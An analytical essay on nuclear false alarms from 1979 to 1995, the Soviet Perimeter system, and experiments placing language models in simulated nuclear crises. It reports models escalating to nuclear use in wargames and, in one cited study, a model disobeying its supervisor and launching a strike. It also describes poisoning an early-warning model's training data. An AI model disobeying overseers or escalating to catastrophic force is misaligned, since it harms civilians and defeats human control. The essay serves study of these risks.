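On 9 November 1979, the screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some sensors. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference dismissed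 the attack in under six minutes, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) claims that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks and had the official reports, but he was also defending his own department.

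Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified files on these alarms, calls that a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate exactly how the fault had occurred.

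Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at several command posts at once. The posts were all receiving the same false data from NORAD, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error.

Some alarms came from real launches. In March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House document published by the National Security Archive. The sensors were working properly, so a second sensor would only have confirmed the launch. Officers needed time to follow the missiles' paths. They ended their conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles were falling on Kamchatka,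 in the Soviet Far East.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

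According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no military sense, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the conference had already set its departure in motion.

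A faulty chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see this because they had no display of their own outgoing messages. On 6 June, the fault recurred while they were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

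NORAD then changed the test message and installed the missing display. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brzezinski (1980) circulated a fact sheet describing a secure telephone link that would let the centres override a false computer warning by voice.

The most famous story about these alarms may also date from June 1980. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association puts it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that night's alarm. Gates was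 repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the story is weaker evidence of how close a warning came to reaching the president than the memos are.

### How dangerous the American alarms were

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. A 46-cent chip failed, but people recognised the failure and nobody took an irreversible step. But GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million.

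Both judgements can be right. Starting a bomber's engines is still many steps short of dropping a bomb, but the other side may notice. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, which American officers would then see. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

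Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the officers' success is too little evidence of what would happen in worse circumstances. Nervous officials might have launched the bombers if a false alarm had come during a political crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought a policy change had weakened the safeguards in the late 1970s, when planners added an option to launch before confirming that an attack was under way.

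Vaddi, Biden's former arms control adviser, disagrees. He told ChinaTalk that a stronger safety culture has made false alarms and accidents much less likely, though not impossible. But his examples are warheads with safer explosives and missiles without liquid fuel, which reduce the risk of an accidental explosion and do not prevent false warnings. The repairs at NORAD support his case better. According to Blair, warning systems kept failing after 1980, but the failures no longer set off alerts.

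Hart and Goldwater also raised a danger that the debate tends to neglect. The command posts seemed confused for a while after they had recognised the June data as false, and officers looking for a computer fault might have missed a real attack that began then. Training officers to distrust the machine makes this error more likely.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is much less well documented. Most of the story comes from interviews that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov gave after the Cold War, and from the memoir of a general he reported to. Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable.

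Petrov had little to check the warning against. Specialists watching the satellite's images could not see a missile, but they were a support service, and the computer's finding was supposed to override theirs. Ground radars could not have detected a real missile until it came over the horizon many minutes later, and Petrov's superiors would have needed as much of its half-hour flight as possible to respond. He reported a malfunction after about five minutes. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

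Stanislav Petrov gave two main reasons for judging the 1983 alarm false. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellite system because it was new. Neither reason came from the satellite, so his judgement was a separate check, but it was fallible. An American planner who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have started with a few missiles. The same reasoning would also have failed the Americans in 1979, when their screens showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected.

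Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed on the alarm as real, the General Staff and the political leadership would still have had to decide, and they might have waited for the radars. The decision would have come at a bad time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a 1990 report by a U.S. presidential intelligence board found that Washington may have inadvertently put relations on "a hair trigger" in 1983.

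On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the operators. On their radar, the rocket could have been a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the mobile system he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they could tell that it was not heading for Russia.

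By most accounts, Yeltsin had less than ten minutes to decide, but there is no public log of what his advisers told him or when the radar crews ruled out an attack. Specialists still disagree about whether he seriously considered retaliating or the military was just following procedure. The simplest safeguard in this case was a message that Norway had already sent, and better radar would not have replaced it.

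### How much a second check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why officers are right to doubt even a very good sensor. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time.

In 100 million such moments, an attack would be under way in 1,000. The sensor would detect 990 of these attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms in the other 99,999,000 moments. Only 990 of the roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. Even with an excellent sensor, false alarms outnumber real ones because attacks are so rare.

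A second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first sensor's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones. The chance of attack after both alarms is 980 out of 1,080, or about 91 per cent. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001).

If the second screen only repeats the data from the first, it confirms every alarm, real or false, and the chance that an alarm is real stays at 1 per cent. This happened in November 1979, when several command posts showed the same false attack.

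Real systems are usually somewhere in between, and a modest overlap in false alarms removes most of the second sensor's value. Suppose that a shared fault, such as a bug in common software, makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. Both sensors then report about 10,000 false alarms instead of 100, and the chance of attack after two alarms is only about 9 per cent.

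| Evidence | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100,000 beforehand | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 1,000 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| One alarm, repeated on another screen | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 9% | 91% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, and an independent sensor that detects nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

The bottom row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when officers received a warning and then found that the sensors showed nothing. After such a finding, an attack is extremely unlikely in peacetime. In a crisis (the right-hand column), the chance of attack is still 1 per cent, which a leader may find hard to ignore. This supports Sagan's point about tension. A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis, even with equally good equipment and officers, because an attack was more plausible to begin with.

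The arithmetic applies to people as well as sensors. An officer adds a check of his own if he can look at raw radar data or knows something about the enemy's plans, but he adds very little if he sees only the computer's conclusion, however conscientious he is. Even an independent check is useless if it takes eight minutes and the leader has to decide in six. Chinese military researchers imagine an American decision made in 90 seconds, which would leave time for almost none of the checks that worked in these cases.

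In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo written days after the June 1980 alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski to invest in command systems that could survive a very large attack. The president could then respond "at a time of our choosing" rather than in the five or ten minutes that NORAD provided.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear, that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order, and built a machine to deal with it. Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", went into service in the mid-1980s. By the usual account, it worked as follows:

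1. The leadership switched the system on, probably in a crisis.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to officers in a deep bunker.
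5. The officers could fire special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos as they flew.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, call Perimeter "semiautonomous" because of the officers in the bunker. They define an automated system as one that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. By that definition, Perimeter was not fully automated. Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless also cite Perimeter as proof that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, which is inconsistent with their definition.

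How much the officers could decide remains in dispute. If they were free to wait, investigate and refuse, Perimeter was mainly a way of handing authority to a surviving human. If they had orders to launch once the conditions were met, the system was almost fully automatic. They would have been deep underground, cut off from Moscow, with little information except the readings that had triggered the system. By the logic of the calculation, they would have been a weak check even if they were free to refuse. When Blair learned of the system, he was uneasy that it used so much automation and so few people.

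Soviet fear of losing the leadership explains Perimeter's design well. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow in well under ten minutes. Leaders who expect to die before they can respond have a strong reason to launch on the first warning. If they trust a system like Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is the best argument for such a system. Perimeter's sensors detected nuclear explosions instead of missiles in flight for the same reason, so the sunlight that misled Petrov's satellites would not have triggered it.

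But a nuclear explosion from an accident or a terrorist attack, combined with a communications failure, might look like the start of a war. The blast could itself cut the link to the leadership, so the explosion and the communications failure would not be independent checks. Perimeter also moved the power to start a nuclear war from the top leaders to a few officers during a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose another reason for a state to automate. A threat to use nuclear weapons can be hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, and a leader can make it more believable by handing the launch to a computer that would proceed regardless of the consequences. This is a poor explanation of Perimeter, because the threat works only if the enemy knows about the machine, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret. But a future government could be tempted to automate for this reason, and would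 then want to publicize its system.

The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that only Russian declassification could settle how Perimeter had developed. A commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that the system still existed, but he did not publish its rules of operation. It is unknown whether the current version uses AI.

### Gaps in the record

None of these alarms ended in a nuclear launch, but the system could still have been very dangerous. The four American threat assessment conferences, the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket make seven cases. If each had carried a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still have been about a 48 per cent chance that all seven ended peacefully. A war would also probably have destroyed many of the records and killed many of the people who would now be studying them.

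Even the American archive is incomplete. Brown told Carter about a false alert on 28 May 1980 that the public did not learn of until 2012. After the November 1979 alarm, unnamed sources told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Most of the declassified memos come from people who were responsible for the system or worked close to it, and who had reasons to stress that it had handled the alarms.

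There is hardly any public record of Chinese false alarms. This may be partly because a false warning mattered less while China planned to retaliate only after an attack. As China develops the ability to launch before incoming missiles land, its officers will face the problem that American and Soviet officers faced. Outsiders do not know whether China has already had a serious false alarm or, if so, what its officers learned from it.

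The machines in these cases were also much simpler than a modern AI system. A chip that turned zeros into twos generated an attack warning that made no sense, and the officers soon noticed. A trained model that misread sunlight or a research rocket might generate a plausible warning, with consistent numbers on every screen and a convincing written summary. Officers could still catch the error if they had the raw sensor data, a few minutes to study it, and enough doubt about the model to check.

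## Experiments on people and AI models in nuclear decisions

Researchers cannot stage a nuclear crisis to test whether an officer would doubt a convincing but false warning. Instead, they have given volunteers simpler tasks and an AI adviser, asked British politicians how they would respond to a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and put language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers.

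### Trust in automated advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Participants did an identification task in a security setting, with help from either a person or an AI system.

People's errors varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Errors also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent the helper was said to be. If knowledge itself causes this pattern, a short introductory course could leave an officer more trusting than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, and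 people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in other ways.

Either error can cancel the benefit of having a person in the loop. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 assessments and gets 50 wrong. An officer who catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct assessments leaves about 35 errors. If automation bias means the officer catches only a tenth of the mistakes, about 55 errors remain, slightly more than the system would have made alone. If a more accurate system gets only 10 assessments wrong, an officer who catches half of those mistakes but still overrules 1 per cent of the correct assessments raises the total to about 15.

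Let *e* be the share of assessments the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the officer catches, and *o* the share of correct assessments that the officer overrules. The officer reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*. This comparison treats all errors equally, which a nuclear command would not do. A government might accept several needless delays to avoid one false confirmation of an attack.

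Warning officers train for their work and practise with their equipment, so they may do better than the public sample. But a president may have had only a few briefings on the warning system, and could be more like the participants who knew a little about AI than like the officers who run the system.

### Threats backed by an automatic launch

Automation can also influence people who don't use it, because a leader can threaten them with it. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test their idea that a nuclear threat is easier to believe when a computer will carry it out.

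Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but did not explicitly threaten a nuclear response. In the second, he publicly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin had ordered this in the ordinary way. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

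Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking participants how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and effectiveness by asking whether they would still support crossing it. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left people in control.

| Sample | More credible? | More effective? | Greater expected risk of an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
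| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. But participants shown the automated threat had read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, whereas a real system might let him cancel. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later studies to make the test harder.

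Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed politicians because earlier research had found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions. Automation made the members of parliament more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat from such a strange new threat. Both explanations are plausible, but the sample is small and the effect modest, so it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone replicates it.

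A leader who wanted to frighten an opponent could get most of the benefit of an automated threat without automating anything. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, an explicit threat under human control raised the politicians' ratings by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, about 70 per cent of the 0.56-point increase from an automated threat. The experiment also favoured automation by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real leader would have to prove this to an enemy who suspected a bluff.

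Even so, a small advantage gives a government a reason to abandon restraint. In the earlier example of two states, automated launch was unattractive because its benefit was smaller than the accident risk to the state that adopted it. Leverage in a crisis would add to that benefit. If both rivals automated, they would lose much of this leverage, because each could threaten the other in the same way, but they would still face the accident risk. The temptation is probably weaker for China as long as it keeps its no-first-use policy, because the threat in these studies was to use nuclear weapons first.

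In the public samples, explicit nuclear threats also increased support for British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. In the first study, automation did not significantly add to these reactions. A leader already prepared to make an open nuclear threat might therefore expect little further diplomatic harm from automating it.

### Language models as national leaders

Experiments with language models are cheaper, and a researcher can run the same crisis many times. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision-makers for imaginary countries, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. But all five models escalated early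 on, some of them suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in a few outlying cases.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts, whereas most of this research has no human comparison. Both groups responded to a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed. These results are evidence of a difference under some conditions, but they cannot show how either group would have handled nuclear weapons.

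Those models are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones in 2025, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Fujimoto and Benz report that in some of these simulations, a model disobeyed its supervisor's commands and launched a nuclear strike.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most elaborate nuclear games so far. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another and against copies of themselves. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

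On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed the chosen action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

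At least one side reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Claude reached that level in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures may overstate how often a weapon exploded, because Payne counts every option from a limited strike upwards, including two that are threats against cities. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lesser choices to that level.

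No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took, in 6.9 per cent of choices, was to return its forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Deadlines had the most striking effect, especially on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, the model lost all four games against other models, and its median peak escalation was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time. A test without time pressure could therefore have been very misleading about how the model would behave in a crisis.

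Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details. Two of the four deadline scenarios described a threat to the country's or government's survival. In one, whoever hesitates "faces total annihilation", and success requires decisive nuclear action. But another concerned mining rights, with no threat to national survival, and GPT-5.2 still reached the level of tactical use in both of its games. This suggests that a deadline can matter even without a threat to survival, though the evidence is only two games.

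### How the rules shape the result

In Payne's games, the side that took the more extreme action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a player with a large enough lead won. A player who conceded therefore usually lost territory. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had reached the level of nuclear use, which gave players another reason to reach it. A player could also win with a nuclear strike, and the rules for mutual destruction applied only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

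Payne suggests that the models' refusal to concede may come from their training, or from a belief that any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring could explain it more simply. Several scenarios also included explicit warnings that the models would lose allies or invite new challenges if they backed down.

Payne addresses the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replies that the models need some recognisable context, that each model played both countries, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This answers the worry about historical roles well, but it doesn't resolve the worry about scoring, because a scoring rule that pushes every player to escalate can still leave large differences among them.

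In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Rian Touchent made the incentive to launch even stronger, this time on purpose. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win. Some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the question as a game.

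Touchent had each of the nine models play each version 30 times. Five launched in nearly every condition. Whether the other four launched depended partly on the language of the prompt. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese.

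To find out why, he kept the English prompt and changed only the language in which he told Claude Sonnet to reason. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Touchent thinks Japanese may bring up associations with the victims of atomic bombing, because the model's Japanese reasoning often mentioned human lives and moral duty. He cannot confirm this because he cannot inspect the training data.

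Whether language affects a model's decisions matters for comparing American and Chinese systems, since Chinese officers would presumably use a model in Chinese. Touchent tested English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, but not Chinese. Payne worked only in English, as did Jensen and colleagues.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, ran a much simpler test. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by their experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The exercise ended after one choice, with no opponent and no score. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

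Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The developer's country does not explain the difference between models, because the two that made threats most often, GLM and DeepSeek, and the one that chose nuclear options least often, ERNIE, are all Chinese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the set-up:

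| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game in which launching guarantees victory | Launched in every English run |
| Payne | Lead a country for many turns, with territory going to the side that escalates further | Reached the level of tactical use in 64% of games, and in all those with a deadline |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a single crisis, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

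Part of the gap between the last two rows exists because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would resort to nuclear use in about 28 per cent of games of that length. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent, even though its rate in single questions was below 2 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios, the presence of an opponent, and Payne's broad definition of nuclear use. None of these rates is a valid estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

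### Comparing games with real crises

Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but people playing a game would be a fairer comparison, because real leaders knew that millions of people could die, while the models faced no consequences. People in games sometimes choose to use nuclear weapons too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2023) with military officers, government officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. Those groups faced a different crisis under different rules from the models, so the figures do not show whether people are more cautious than models.

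Payne suggests that leaders may have avoided nuclear war partly through luck, and that the nuclear taboo might break in a severe enough crisis. He also thinks models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis. His games cannot distinguish between these explanations. Running the same scenarios with human players would help, though even they would know the weapons were imaginary.

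Schwartz and Horowitz accept the lack of real stakes in exchange for control over what people read. No leader has publicly used an automated launch system to blackmail another country, so there is no historical record to study. A survey can isolate the effect of automation by keeping the rest of the story the same, but it cannot reproduce the pressure on a politician who has to choose while allies and intelligence officers give conflicting advice.

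Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested. He said that 21 games were enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all his findings statistically. Jensen and colleagues limit their results to the exact versions they tested, but they have released their scenarios and answers so others can put the same questions to newer models. A military would still have to test its own system, since added documents, instructions and tools can change how a model responds.

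No government is known to use a language model to decide on a nuclear launch, and Payne writes that "no one proposes" it. Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, is more concerned with models that help to assess a crisis or prepare options. Jensen and colleagues defend their multiple-choice format partly by noting that planners also give leaders several courses of action to compare. But the format leaves out things a good adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, models that rejected the listed actions tended to combine them or attach conditions, for example by pairing diplomacy with pressure.

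### Models that decide and models that advise

A government that delegated a nuclear decision to an AI model could get a different result by running the program again. This is a reason to keep AI from deciding, even if models are not always aggressive. In the escalation questions from Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model selected a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

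More consistent models would not solve this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. Jensen and colleagues could not say whether those answers were wrong, because the experts who wrote the scenarios did not set correct answers. Engineers can test a radar classifier against known missile launches, but they have no comparable way to test whether a model makes the right choice about nuclear war. The right choice depends partly on what a country's leaders value.

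An officer who receives advice from a model can correct some of its faults by asking the same question several times, changing the order of the options, or replacing one country with another. Across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and uses was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a review of a small sample of answers, a quarter of those in which China was the acting state mentioned its no-first-use policy. An officer who noticed such a gap could ask what assumptions lay behind it.

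Such checks take time, and an officer in a hurry would probably ask only once. The answer would include a reason but no indication that another run might produce a different recommendation. If the model proposed a nuclear threat, the officer might reject it but still begin to see threats as a normal option. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could make nuclear threats more routine.

The largest question this research leaves open is whether officers would accept such advice. The crisis games measure what models choose with no person involved, and the British surveys measure how people react to a threat with no model to consult. Horowitz and Kahn did pair people with an AI adviser, but in a simple identification task. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change people's decisions. A useful experiment would give trained warning officers the same false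 alarm, some with only the sensor data and others with a confident AI summary as well, and compare how many in each group reported an attack.

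## How a nuclear crisis could escalate while humans still decide

A leader who personally orders a nuclear strike complies with the Lima sentence even if the warning was false or the briefing lasted two minutes. Strategic analysts have therefore looked for ways AI could lead a person to order a strike without making the decision itself. Five come up repeatedly: wrong or manipulated warning data, less time to decide, AI-aided tracking of missiles and submarines, cyber operations, and conventional attacks that hit nuclear forces by mistake.

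Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, 2025) call escalation deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised acts. One crisis can combine all three. A targeting program might misidentify a missile truck, officers might approve a strike on it without foreseeing how the other side would interpret the strike, and that side's leader might then deliberately order a nuclear attack.

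### False and manipulated warnings

A faulty sensor or misleading training examples might cause a model to report an attack that is not happening. If officers cannot check the report independently, or have no time to, they pass it on. A leader who believes missiles are on their way may order retaliation before they land.

The closest precedent, the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983, was accidental. AI would give an adversary new ways to cause such an error deliberately. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the U.S. State Department, describes attackers who tamper with the data a model learns from or the data it receives in use. For example, an attacker could add pictures of real missile launches to a training set and label them as forest fires. Engineers who inspected only the program's code would find nothing wrong, because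 the code would be unchanged.

A country has little reason to convince its rival that a nuclear attack is under way, since the rival might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack. But a third party might want to provoke a war between two others. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that American and Chinese experts have discussed this danger. Tampering can do harm even if it fools nobody, because officers who know that someone may have corrupted their data may doubt accurate reports too. Wehsener and colleagues warn that this could paralyse decisions or cause inadvertent escalation.

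Su and colleagues think that fear of missing a precise, stealthy strike could push governments to adopt AI in warning systems sooner and more widely. Lowering any detector's threshold makes it miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

The best reason to doubt this route is that people may not believe the AI. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players trusted human advisers more than AI decision-support tools and discounted the tools' output. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it may not last. The researchers suspect that unfamiliarity explains some of the distrust, and note that automated systems already do much of the work in military surveillance. Radar that works independently of the model would be a more dependable safeguard than distrust. Direct sensor data provided this kind of check in 1979.

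The 2022 U.S. wording covers this route to escalation, but it cannot ensure that the person acting on a warning can tell whether it is true. The Lima sentence covers the route only if "control" includes the information a leader receives.

### Less time to decide

AI can also speed up a crisis even if it makes no errors. If one side uses it to plan and carry out conventional strikes faster, the other side has to respond faster too. Its staff may rely on software to summarise events and draft options, and its leader has less time to ask what the software left out. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders will choose from options written by algorithms and overlook more creative solutions.

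During their May 2025 conflict, India fired supersonic BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think such short decision times give Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its nuclear response.

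But Pakistan had only 30 seconds because the missile was fast and the two countries are neighbours. The missile reportedly had AI-based guidance, which could make it more accurate but would not explain the short time. Pakistan also did not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States and China are much further apart, though Su and colleagues point out that distance gives less protection to American bases in Asia.

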